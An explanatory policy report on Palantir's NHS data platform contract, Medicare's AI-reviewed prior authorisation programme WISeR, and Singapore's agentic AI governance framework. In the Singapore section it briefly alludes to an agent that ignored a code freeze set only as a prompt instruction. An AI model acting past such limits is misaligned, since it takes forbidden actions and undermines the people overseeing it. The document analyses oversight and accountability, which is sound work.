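A hospital keeps its information in many separate systems, such as one for referrals and another for beds. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing that June, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt describes the platform as an overlay on these systems. Staff can ask a question that needs several kinds of data and get one combined answer. Palantir's existing product, Foundry, does this work, and the NHS and its suppliers build applications on it. On some wards, a screen has replaced the whiteboard that listed which patients were ready to go home. Other applications help staff schedule operations or manage cancer care.

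Palantir's NHS software is mainly a data platform with some decision aids. In the uses that ministers and officials described to the committee, it gathers and arranges information and staff decide what to do, so none of these uses involves an AI agent. Journalists often call the software AI, however. For example, The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* refers to Palantir's "flagship AI system".

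Control of the platform would matter much more if hospitals ran agents on it. Suppose a hospital added an agent that fills cancelled slots in its operating theatres. The agent would read the waiting list, check the beds and book a patient, all through the platform. Whoever ran the platform could influence what data the agent can read, what it can change and what the logs record. If the NHS later left Palantir, it would have to reconnect or replace the agent as well, and the staff who used to make the bookings might have moved to other jobs.

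Software updates would also become riskier. Under clause 5.8 of NHS England's contract, the *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), Palantir must give three months' notice of most new software, but not of updates to its cloud software. An update that rearranges a screen may inconvenience a ward for a morning, but one that changes how an agent chooses patients could cause the same wrong booking in a hundred hospitals, much as one new model misdirected the Californian payments in the BNY example. The NHS should insist on notice and testing of updates before it lets agents act through the platform.

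### Who controls the data

NHS trusts run hospitals, and integrated care boards plan and pay for care in each region. Each trust or board that joins gets its own version of the platform and has complete control over who may use it, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. NHS England, the national body, has another version for national data. Under data protection law, the NHS is the controller, which decides how to use the data, and Palantir is a processor, which may only follow the NHS's instructions.

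NHS England says that Palantir cannot sell NHS data or train an AI model on it. The contract supports this, but it allows NHS England to make exceptions. Clause 18 forbids Palantir to use the data for anything but the service "without the Authority's prior written consent", and the Authority is NHS England.

NHS England also barred the platform's supplier from owning the technology that protects patients' privacy, Tech Monitor's *UK companies take on Palantir for £480m NHS data contract* reported before the award. A different company, IQVIA, won the contract for that technology, according to Tech Monitor's *Palantir awarded huge contract to run NHS's Federated Data Platform*.

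Palantir engineers' access to identifiable patient data caused a dispute in 2026. Data passes from the trusts to the national version through a staging area, where it can still identify patients. Martin Wrigley, an MP, told the committee that Palantir engineers and others now had administrator access to this area whenever they wanted and without giving a reason. Preet Kaur Gill, then the health minister responsible, replied that all access required a legitimate purpose and had a time limit. Ayub Bhayat, the official in charge of the platform, said that outside contractors must renew their access every three months and that a separate team within NHS England audits it.

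The contract is closer to Gill's account. Palantir must allow audits, may use the data only to provide the service, and may not try to identify patients unless NHS England asks it to as part of that service. But these terms don't show how many engineers have access or what they have looked at. Gill conceded that NHS England's own risk assessment had mentioned only NHS staff when describing who had access. After that error, an outside auditor's report on the access logs would be more reassuring than another statement from NHS England.

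Outsiders cannot see what Palantir would owe if it lost patient data, because NHS England redacted that part of the contract's liability clause. NHS England redacted even more of the first version it published, including most of the section on protecting personal data, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024).

### The break clause that was not one

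The official notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register, values NHS England's contract with Palantir at £182.2 million until February 2027 and forecasts that it could reach £330 million. NHS England pays for what it uses and has not committed to either sum. News reports usually describe a £330 million contract with a break clause in early 2027, but neither detail is quite right.

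Gill (2026) explained in *Palantir*, a written answer to Parliament, that the contract has an initial term of three years, with options to extend it by two years, then one, then one more. Under clause 4.1, it ends automatically after the initial term unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants an extension. Ben Coleman, an MP on the committee, correctly told the hearing that this was a choice to extend and not a break clause. Bhayat wrongly said that NHS England must give notice "if we are not extending it".

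NHS England would have lost Palantir if it had done nothing, whereas under a real break clause the contract continues unless the customer ends it. Ministers therefore had to choose the company again, which made them more clearly responsible for the decision than if they had let a contract run.

The stated end dates for the initial term also differ. Ministers say March 2027, while Contracts Finder lists 15 February 2027. Ninety days before 15 February is 17 November 2026. Bhayat hoped to tell Palantir by early autumn but gave December as the latest possible date, which could have been too late. Ministers announced the extension on 16 November.

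Leaving in the middle of a term is more expensive, because NHS England may owe Palantir a termination payment. One exception covers changes to Palantir's standard platform terms, which Palantir can make with three months' notice. If NHS England reasonably believes that a change would harm it and the two cannot agree, NHS England may end the contract at once and pay nothing. This gives some protection against a supplier that worsens its terms once a customer depends on it, provided the customer has an alternative to switch to.

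### What the NHS would take with it

NHS England owns the material it commissions. The most valuable part is the "canonical data model", a common way of recording everything from dates to diagnoses so that data from different hospitals match.

| Item | Who owns it | What happens if the NHS leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | NHS | Palantir returns or deletes it on instruction |
| Common data model | NHS England | The NHS keeps it |
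| Tools that the NHS built or commissioned | NHS England | The NHS keeps them but may have to rebuild parts |
| Foundry | Palantir | The NHS loses the cloud software |

Layla Moran, who chairs the committee, repeated a comparison of the platform to a Netflix subscription, in which everything disappears when the customer stops paying. This is true of Foundry, since clause 17.11 licenses cloud software only for as long as the contract lasts, but not of the data or the common model. Gill was right that the NHS could take its tools to a new supplier, but this may be harder than she made it sound. For example, the NHS may own a discharge tool's rules for identifying patients who are ready to leave, but still have to rewrite the screens and data links that it built with Foundry's components.

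Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault. A customer who moves to another bank can take the contents of the deposit box but must leave behind the vault's tools, which the customer may never have fully understood. Shadbolt advised MPs to get a guarantee that the common data model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property. The contract partly addresses this. If Palantir discovers that software written specially for the NHS contains rights the NHS has no licence for, it must report this within ten days, even after the contract ends.

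Wrigley also said that know-how under the contract "belongs entirely to Palantir". If he meant clause 21.7, he overstated it, because that clause does not make either side the owner. It lets either side keep using techniques and ideas it picked up during the work, as long as it does not disclose confidential information or infringe the other's rights.

In practice the clause still favours Palantir, because the company's engineers have learned how English hospitals schedule operations and can use that experience elsewhere. Hennessy told MPs that the NHS, by contrast, had lost skilled data staff to voluntary redundancy, and Bhayat confirmed that NHS England and the regional boards would have fewer digital staff.

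### Why leaving is hard

The trusts that gain most from the platform will find it hardest to leave. A hospital that used to run its waiting list on spreadsheets gets a large improvement but has no other system to fall back on. Hennessy agreed with Moran that such places are most at risk of lock-in. His own regional board, in Greater Manchester, built its system from parts it can replace one at a time. The board says it can match anything the platform does for a board, and its system also includes family doctors' records. But according to Gill, Greater Manchester's hospitals use Palantir's platform.

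NHS England argues that it has limited the risk of lock-in. It commits to only a few years at a time, can export its data at any time, and its contract includes terms for moving to another supplier. It keeps patients' main records in other systems, trains its own engineers, and runs a "Solution Exchange" where other companies can offer applications for the platform. It also has step-in rights, which let it take control of the service in an extreme event.

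Many public contracts have fewer protections than this one. But step-in rights are of little use without people who can run the service, so the loss of data staff weakens the exit plan. Shadbolt also doubted that a rival could yet use the Solution Exchange to compete with an existing application, such as the one for cancer patients.

Rob Thompson, the health department's chief digital officer, told MPs that changing supplier can take one to three years. The NHS would have to stop developing the current platform while the new one caught up, so the benefits would stall. NHS England's original procurement alone took more than 15 months. Gill pointed out that the housing ministry had recently stopped using Palantir for the Homes for Ukraine scheme. This shows that a government department can leave, but a single refugee scheme is much easier to move than software in more than a hundred trusts.

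The NHS could measure how hard it would be to leave Palantir. A few trusts could export their data, rebuild one tool on another company's software and run both versions side by side for a month. This would cost little next to the £330 million contract, and ministers would learn how long a move takes and which parts fail. Bain advises that a way of stopping an agent doesn't count until someone has tested it, and the same applies to a way of leaving a supplier.

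### How many trusts use it

Gill told the committee that 170 trusts had signed up to the platform and 139 were "live" on it. But a health department official, cited by the London Review of Books and quoted in The Week, said that 52 of the 139 used no applications, which would leave 87 using at least one.

This is hard to reconcile with Bhayat's evidence. He said that 117 of the 134 acute trusts, which run general hospitals, were using the platform and benefiting from it by the end of March, against a contractual target of 100. Perhaps some trusts benefit from the platform without using its standard applications, for instance through dashboards they built themselves. NHS England could settle the question by publishing how many people use each tool at each trust every week.

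The number of trusts that have signed up is weak evidence that they want or need the platform, although Thompson treated it as an indicator of this. The national planning guidance of October 2025 said that trusts "should" sign a memorandum, though Bhayat insisted that this was not an order. Savage Minds' *The NHS and Palantir* reports that Medact, a health campaign group that wants the contract to end, found through freedom of information requests that some trusts had signed and then postponed the work, while many others used the platform only sporadically.

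### Whether it helps patients

NHS England says the discharge tool reduced delayed discharges by 15%. The Week, citing The BMJ, reports that the Health Foundation, a think tank, found "no noticeable improvement" in hospitals with the tool compared with hospitals without it. Both can be true if delays fell about as much in the hospitals without the tool.

The Health Foundation's approach is better because it takes into account what happened elsewhere. It isn't conclusive, since hospitals that chose the tool may have had worse problems to begin with. According to NHS data reported by Koopman (2026) in *NHS data counters claims*, the tool cut delays by as much as 28%, which is the best result rather than the usual one.

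In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation said that NHS England did not have enough evidence to claim that the platform was directly responsible for better performance. According to the committee's letter to Gill, summarised in Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*, NHS England had itself acknowledged a lack of evidence for the benefits.

Palantir claims to be helping the NHS deliver 99,000 more operations. Foxglove, a campaign group that wants the company out of the NHS, replies that nearly a third of trusts with the scheduling tool performed fewer procedures after they got it. Neither figure isolates the software's effect, because the number of operations can also change for other reasons, such as a trust hiring surgeons or a theatre flooding.

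Shorter waiting lists can mislead too. Hennessy explained that the platform helps trusts find "ghost patients", who have died, already had their treatment or no longer need it. If a list of 1,000 people includes 150 ghost patients, removing them shortens it by 15% without anyone getting treatment sooner. Accurate lists are still worth having, but trusts can clean their lists with other software.

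MPs at the hearing gave different accounts of an 84% figure in that day's Financial Times. Andrew George said that one London trust, Chelsea and Westminster, had cut its outpatient waiting list by 84%, while Coleman said that the hospital in the article got 84% of the platform's benefit. The hearing alone is not enough evidence to repeat either claim.

George also quoted a minister's statement that the platform could bring benefits of up to £2.4 billion over time. That maximum is about seven times the £330 million forecast for the contract, but it is also a forecast. The full cost is higher than the contract because trusts spend their own money and staff time on the platform, and Hennessy said nobody had properly established those local costs. A government review rated the programme green in July 2025, which means the rollout was on track but doesn't show whether patients were better off.

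The most convincing case for the platform is more modest than the official claims. Hennessy, who is otherwise critical, said trusts and boards with poor technology clearly benefit. Bhayat told MPs that the NHS can set up a vaccination programme on the platform in weeks, and had recently used it for meningitis B. A hospital that works from spreadsheets probably gains a good deal, while one that already has good software may gain nothing. National totals don't show this difference, which ought to decide which trusts use the platform.

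Better evidence is coming slowly. According to The Week, the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, was still reviewing the platform's rollout and costs shortly before ministers announced their decision, and planned to report in the winter. Imperial College London is evaluating the platform for NHS England, but its final report is not due until 2029.

### The advice to leave

Two parliamentary committees advised ministers to end Palantir's NHS contract. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the company's presence in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness", according to Pulse's *Government urged to end Palantir contract before single patient record is developed*. The Doctors' Association UK says in *MPs' warning over Palantir's NHS contract welcomed* (2026) that the committee's report urged the government to use the 2027 break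 clause.

The Health and Social Care Committee followed with a letter in July. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026) reports that the committee said "serious mistrust" of Palantir could deter patients from sharing their data. The committee also argued that other tools could bring similar benefits.

Palantir sees much of the opposition as political. Louis Mosley, who helps run its British business, urged the government not to give in to "ideologically motivated campaigners", according to a press report in Salisbury CND's *MP rejects Palantir's claims*. The company has long said that it sells software and does not collect, use or sell personal data. Tom Watson, a former Labour MP and now a Palantir executive, said the company was proud to help the NHS perform more operations, discharge patients faster and shorten the wait for cancer results (The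 New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*). Thompson told MPs that the platform works "incredibly well" and that most hospitals have nothing as good.

Gill argued that the NHS cannot choose suppliers by political preference and must judge them on capability, value and legal compliance. That is a sound rule for procurement, but reputation also affects how well this platform works. According to The Guardian, officials had privately warned her department's previous head that Palantir's name would put trusts off. If trusts don't use the platform and patients withhold their data, the NHS gets less for its money, even if the software is excellent and the fears are exaggerated.

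The contract gives the NHS little help with this. Clause 5.8 forbids Palantir from bringing NHS England into disrepute, but covers only conduct "in relation to this Agreement". Palantir's work for foreign armies or immigration police would probably fall outside the clause.

### Staying until 2029

Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the government's review had concluded by early November that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive. That conclusion is believable, but largely because the government waited. At the June hearing, Coleman asked whether ministers should decide by the summer so that other companies could prepare. Hennessy agreed that an earlier decision would help, but officials kept to a review that would end in the autumn.

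Campaigners dispute that the choice was so stark. *One end date is not an exit*, by the blogger europeanpowell, relays Foxglove's claim that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. If that is right, ministers could have let the contract lapse in 2027 and switched gradually. They would still have had to pay for the support and begin a tender at once.

On 16 November James Frith, who had succeeded Gill, told MPs that the contract would run until March 2029. A tender for its replacement will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes Frith as calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The government wants open standards and more British technology, though foreign companies may bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid, but Thompson had said in June that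 nothing stopped it from bidding for government work.

Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". The Good Law Project, a campaign group, called it "an incredible government climbdown". Hegarty (2026) wrote in Foxglove's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that the decision could be a big step forward but gave Palantir two more years. Palantir's reading fits the immediate effect best, since the company keeps the work and may be able to win it again.

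The timetable is also tight. An 18-month tender that starts on 1 July 2027 will finish at the start of January 2029, about three months before the contract ends. If it starts after September 2027, it will finish after the contract ends. Ministers have just decided that four months is too short for a change of supplier. Unless the 18 months include the move to a new supplier, the government will need a much faster transition than Thompson described, support from Palantir after the contract ends, or another extension. The contract still has two optional years, which could keep Palantir in place until March 2031.

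Coleman complained in June that Imperial's evaluation would arrive too late to inform the decision on the extension. Its final report is due in 2029, which may also be too late for the tender. NHS England could ask for interim results by mid-2027, before it writes the requirements for the next platform. It could also start the trial moves at a few trusts now, to show bidders what they would have to replace and ministers how long a move takes.

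## Treatment approvals in US Medicare's WISeR programme

Under prior authorisation, a doctor asks an insurer whether it will pay for a treatment before giving it. American private insurers use it widely, but Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, long required it for only a few services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, extended it to 13 more services in six states and chose six private companies to review the requests with AI. The programme is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction).

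WISeR's software can approve a treatment by itself, whereas Palantir's platform in England mostly arranges information for staff. CMS pays the companies that run the software a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a treatment.

### The services and the companies

The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of vertebrae in the neck, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026). The programme excludes emergencies and patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's plan.

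Each company covers one state. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. KFF, a health policy research organisation, estimated that the programme would cover 207,500 patients in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

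The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that participation, which CMS calls voluntary, is voluntary only for the companies. Doctors in the six states cannot avoid review, but they can choose whether it happens before or after treatment. If a doctor skips prior authorisation, Medicare holds the claim after treatment and the company asks for the medical records. The doctor has 45 days to supply them, and the company decides within three days of receiving them. The doctor may therefore never be paid for treatment already given. If the company refuses the main service, Medicare also refuses to pay for certain services that go with it.

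### The case on waste and fraud

Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors who provide more services earn more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, that the plan spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary treatment can also harm patients. The RFA cites a study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

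The strongest example is skin substitutes, which Medicare would be negligent to keep paying for without reviewing the bills. Medicare's spending on them rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to an inspector general's warning reported in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. KFF figures reported by Financial Express show that average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

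But skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on all the WISeR services in 2024. The other services accounted for only $2 billion in total, so the argument about runaway spending hardly applies to a back injection.

CMS also has evidence from its earlier prior authorisation schemes. Medicare spent $51 million on a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, in the last six months of 2019, and $35 million in the same months of 2023. An evaluation of a scheme for routine ambulance trips found no adverse effect on quality of care or access to it. These results support prior authorisation in general, but they provide little evidence about paying reviewers from the savings, which CMS describes as a novel approach.

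### What the software may decide alone

CMS lets the software approve a request without human review. A refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation", must be reviewed by a clinician with relevant expertise. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires the company's own clinicians to confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria before the company issues the refusal.

The guide also allows a company to refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient information, but does not repeat the requirement for a clinician. The request for applications is clearer, stating that a clinician must review every refusal. CMS should put the same words in the guide, because missing paperwork is the kind of fault that a company would want its software to handle on its own.

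So the software has delegated authority to commit public money, but for refusals it is a decision aid. It may not be an AI agent in either role, because a program can compare a file with a checklist and send a letter without planning anything. The public knows little about how these systems work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS to find out more and has published about 1,000 pages of the records it obtained.

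About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This was a sensible fallback for patients, but it meant that requests in Ohio would initially go unreviewed.

The companies should normally decide within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. If they reject a request, the doctor can resubmit it as many times as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who specialises in the condition.

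A formal appeal is harder to reach. Medicare's appeal process covers unpaid claims, not refused requests, so the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay, give the treatment, send the bill and wait for Medicare to reject it. A patient who wants a ruling from somebody other than the company therefore has to risk having to pay for the treatment, which someone living on a pension may be unable to afford.

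### What one refusal earns

The request for applications describes how CMS calculates a company's payment:

payment = average past claim × (1 − share already refused) × company's share × quality adjustment

The average past claim is the average amount Medicare paid over the previous 12 months for claims in that region that included the service, adjusted for current prices. CMS then subtracts the share of claims that Medicare was already refusing as unnecessary before the programme, so that companies don't profit from savings that would have happened anyway.

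Reports differ on the company's share of the savings. In March EFF put it at up to 20%, as did Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Gardner and Schuman, of the news organisation More Perfect Union, put it at 25%. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post by a group that campaigns against the programme, puts it at up to 25%. The maximum is more likely to be 25%, because that post appeared after EFF had obtained the companies' contracts.

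Suppose the average claim for a procedure is $5,000 and Medicare used to refuse 3% of such claims, the rate in CMS's example. Deducting that 3% leaves $4,850. The company earns $1,212.50 at a 25% share or $970 at a 20% share, before any quality adjustment.

| What happens to the request | Company's payment at a 25% share |
|---|---|
| The company approves it at once | $0 |
| The company refuses it and the doctor gives up | $1,212.50 |
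| The doctor resubmits twice within 120 days and the company refuses each time | $1,212.50, paid once |
| The doctor resubmits and the company approves | $0 |
| The patient has the treatment and Medicare pays after an appeal | $0, because CMS takes the money back |

Under CMS's payment rules, a company can't be paid more than once for repeatedly refusing the same patient, and it keeps nothing from a refusal that is overturned. But it still earns money from a wrongful refusal if nobody challenges it. If a company wrongly refuses 100 of these requests, and doctors get 70 reversed but give up on the other 30, the company earns $36,375 from those 30. It would have earned nothing by approving all 100.

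According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the records include a warning from Medicare's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

A refusal costs the company money because a clinician has to review it, while an automatic approval costs almost nothing. But if the clinician takes half an hour and earns $200 an hour, the review costs $100, and the company could gain $1,212.50 from the refusal.

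### What the quality adjustment and audits change

CMS scores each company on its speed, on whether audits find its decisions consistent with Medicare's criteria, on what happens to resubmissions and appeals, and on surveys of doctors and patients. CMS pays a company less if it scores poorly, and considers this adjustment critical to minimising "any adverse incentives".

EFF found in CMS's data reporting guide that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. With a 10% cut, the company in the example earns $1,091.25 for the refusal instead of $1,212.50. A company that would have earned $10 million in a year loses $1 million, but it can recover that with 11% more refusals if they aren't overturned.

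The adjustment also lowers the payment for right and wrong refusals alike, so a fine for each wrongful refusal would be better targeted. If auditors reread one refusal in 20 and recognise every wrongful one they reread, the fine would have to be at least 20 times the $1,212.50 gained from each uncontested wrongful refusal, or $24,250, to cancel that gain.

CMS's power to withhold payments or remove a company from the programme is a stronger deterrent, because a company removed from its state would lose all its income there. CMS could also use this power more easily than the NHS could leave Palantir. Medicare could go back to paying for these services as it did in 2025, whereas the NHS would first have to replace Palantir's software.

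CMS has started to enforce its rules. According to EFF, it sent four of the six companies requests for information or for corrective action plans. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that Virtix had to submit such a plan after missing the 72-hour deadline. This is evidence that CMS checks whether companies meet deadlines. The action against Virtix did not concern wrongful refusals, which are harder to detect because a clinician has to reread the file.

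A newer part of the programme gives the company another reason to refuse requests. From July, starting in Washington, CMS planned to exempt doctors who win approval for at least 90% of ten or more requests, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The exemption is a good idea because it spares reliable doctors the paperwork. But once a doctor is exempt, the company has no more of that doctor's requests to refuse. A doctor with 20 requests needs 18 approvals to qualify, so CMS's auditors should start with refusals that keep a doctor just below the threshold.

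### Results so far

A research letter in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, compared the six states with others. Use of the targeted services fell by about 20%, and epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% between January and June. Services that didn't need prior authorisation showed no significant change, so the programme probably caused the drop. The researchers could not tell whether the treatments patients didn't receive were wasteful or necessary.

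In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. EFF reports that two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

High refusal rates don't prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS picked these services because it suspected waste, and in the first months many doctors probably left out documents they didn't know they needed. The share of refusals that the companies or Medicare later reverse would be a better measure, but neither the Texas estimate nor EFF's summary gives it. The companies have to tell CMS which refusals they reverse on resubmission, so CMS could publish those reversals by company and service. They still wouldn't include wrongful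 refusals that doctors gave up contesting.

Delays are easier to establish. EFF found a request that had waited 83 days, and doctors in Ohio complained of waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number. Medicare's own claims system creates that number, not the company, and CMS warns that this can take 24 to 36 hours because the system runs in batches. Some of the delay that patients blame on AI may therefore come from an old mainframe and a rushed launch.

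CBS News reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old who raises cattle in rural Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours each way every quarter for a spinal injection. When he made the trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He returned about a month later for the injection, which meant ten hours of driving in total. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he stayed at home. Curry got his injection, but a patient who gives up at that point adds to the 15% fall in injections even though no company has refused a request.

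Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state, had back pain so severe that he could not walk. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Virtix refused his steroid injection about three weeks after his doctor prescribed it, and approval took another four weeks. Under CMS's payment formula, Virtix should earn nothing from his case because it eventually approved the injection. The formula does not account for the roughly seven weeks he waited.

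CMS says it will monitor whether patients end up with more surgery, more painkillers or more emergency visits. These outcomes are a better test of whether the 20% was waste than the refusal rates are. The answer also matters for services beyond the current 13. A planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and a three-day wait for these can do far more harm.

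### Did AI refuse the care?

Edgerly's wife, Carel, told Gardner and Schuman that "the AI apparently did not read the chart notes". If Virtix followed CMS's rule, a clinician also reviewed the refusal. Cohere says that its technology is "never used to deny care", and CMS says publicly that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. EFF's summary of the records contains many complaints but doesn't identify a refusal that no clinician reviewed, so the literal claim that AI denied a patient's treatment is unproven.

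Software may still in effect decide some refusals that clinicians sign. When it approves the clear cases and passes on the rest, clinicians see only requests that it has already failed to approve. In Edgerly's case, the clinic may have left the notes out of the request, which would make the refusal a paperwork problem. A clinician may instead have read the notes and judged that they did not meet the criteria. Or the software may have missed a passage and the clinician may have trusted its summary, in which case the software in effect made the decision.

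Virtix could probably tell from its logs which of these happened, but the Edgerlys can't. CMS requires a refusal letter to explain the decision in detail, but its list of required contents does not include the clinician's name, how long the review took or what the software recommended.

### When a clinician's review is real

People tend to accept a computer's advice even when they know enough to reject it, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this by having 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%.

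The effect could be much smaller in WISeR than in reading scans, because a clinician checking a file against Medicare's criteria can often look up whether the patient has had the required physiotherapy. But the experiment is a strong reason not to assume that an expert will catch the software's mistakes just because a rule requires an expert to check.

Time per file is the easiest condition to check, because CMS could compare the number of refusals with the hours that clinicians were logged in. The 20,000 refusals by two companies would have taken clinicians 5,000 hours at 15 minutes each, or 667 hours at two minutes each. If the logged hours were closer to 667, CMS would have good reason to doubt the reviews.

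What the clinician sees matters as much. If clinicians see only "no record of physiotherapy" in a summary, they can do little except agree. With the doctor's notes open, they may find the physiotherapy on page 14. Having clinicians record their own view before seeing the software's recommendation would be safer still, but it would take longer and give up some of the saving the software was meant to provide.

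Clinicians also need to be free to disagree, but they work for a company that can earn $1,212.50 if they refuse and nothing if they approve. A manager can encourage refusals without ordering them, by praising the clinicians with the highest refusal rates or by not renewing the contracts of the others. CMS could forbid companies to tie pay or targets to refusals. It could also send a random share of the files to clinicians who have no stake in the result, at the contractors that already process Medicare's claims.

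If agreeing with the software takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation, a tired clinician will agree more often, so both should take the same effort. A clinician who keeps confirming bad refusals should also hear when auditors or appeals overturn them. Otherwise, the clinician's only feedback will come from the company's own figures.

The rate at which clinicians overrule the software is little evidence by itself of how well they review its recommendations. Suppose the software recommends refusing 1,000 requests and clinicians approve 30 of them. If only those 30 deserved approval, the clinicians caught every mistake. If 150 did, they caught one mistake in five and wrongly refused the other 120 patients. CMS can tell these cases apart only by having independent specialists review a sample of the requests.

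CMS could also run a version of the mammogram experiment on real requests. It could take 1,000 requests that the software would refuse and hide the recommendation from the clinician in a random half. If clinicians refused 400 of the 500 requests with the recommendation shown but only 300 of the 500 with it hidden, showing it would have added about 100 refusals. Outside specialists could then review the requests from both halves and judge whether the extra refusals prevented waste or blocked treatment that Medicare should have covered.

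## Rules on who answers for an agent in Singapore, the European Union and California

CMS governs WISeR through contracts that it wrote for six companies. Most people harmed by an agent have no such contract to protect them and must rely on general law. Singapore has published detailed guidance on agents, but companies do not have to follow it. The European Union and California have binding laws that apply to agents, although lawmakers wrote most of these laws for AI or computers in general.

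### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. Josephine Teo, the country's digital minister, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to a press release from her ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current text, version 1.5, dates from May and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

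IMDA advises deployers to ask first whether a job needs an agent, because a fixed routine is sometimes better. They should then consider how much harm a mistake would do and how likely one is. The harm depends on what data the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its changes. Mistakes are more likely if the task is complex, the agent chooses its own method, or it reads outside material such as web pages. In May IMDA added the risk of relying on a supplier's agent whose workings the deployer cannot see.

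Dayos, an automation company, supplied one of the framework's case studies. It let an agent handle requests to its own IT help desk after scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Act once the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
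| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The first tier looks riskier than Dayos acknowledges. The person who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, so an impostor who asks for a new password will confirm it. Dayos can reset the password again, but it cannot take back whatever the impostor has already read, and the next audit may be two weeks away.

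IMDA prefers to limit agents through software rather than through instructions in a prompt. Software limits would have protected Lemkin better than his code freeze, which was only an instruction. IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, recorded on a central list, and no more access than the person who authorises it has.

IMDA would let a deployer tie that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Only a person is satisfactory, because a supervising agent cannot answer for anything and each member of a department can assume that somebody else will. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a minister, took the stricter view in Parliament in November, saying "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us". Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is building an internal register of the agents that public bodies deploy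 and the officers responsible for them.

### Who does what inside the company

IMDA suggests how a deployer might divide responsibility among four groups. The furniture maker could apply this to its invoice agent as follows.

| Group | What IMDA suggests it handle | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Senior decision makers | Permitted uses, limits on data, escalation | The finance director sets the £5,000 limit |
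| Product team | Design, testing, monitoring, teaching users | Engineers try the agent on last year's invoices |
| Security team | Basic protections, simulated attacks | A tester sends it forged invoices |
| Users | Following the rules, reporting faults | A clerk reports a wrong payment |

Each group has a sensible job, but none is clearly responsible for a payment to a forger. Joshi and colleagues relay an account of this problem in financial companies. The product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and compliance staff own the policy, so when a customer challenges a decision, no team can reconstruct who authorised it.

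The Singapore office of the accountancy firm PwC, one of IMDA's case studies, has a better arrangement for agents that draft internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the agents, while other teams advise, build and review. IMDA could recommend such an owner to all organisations.

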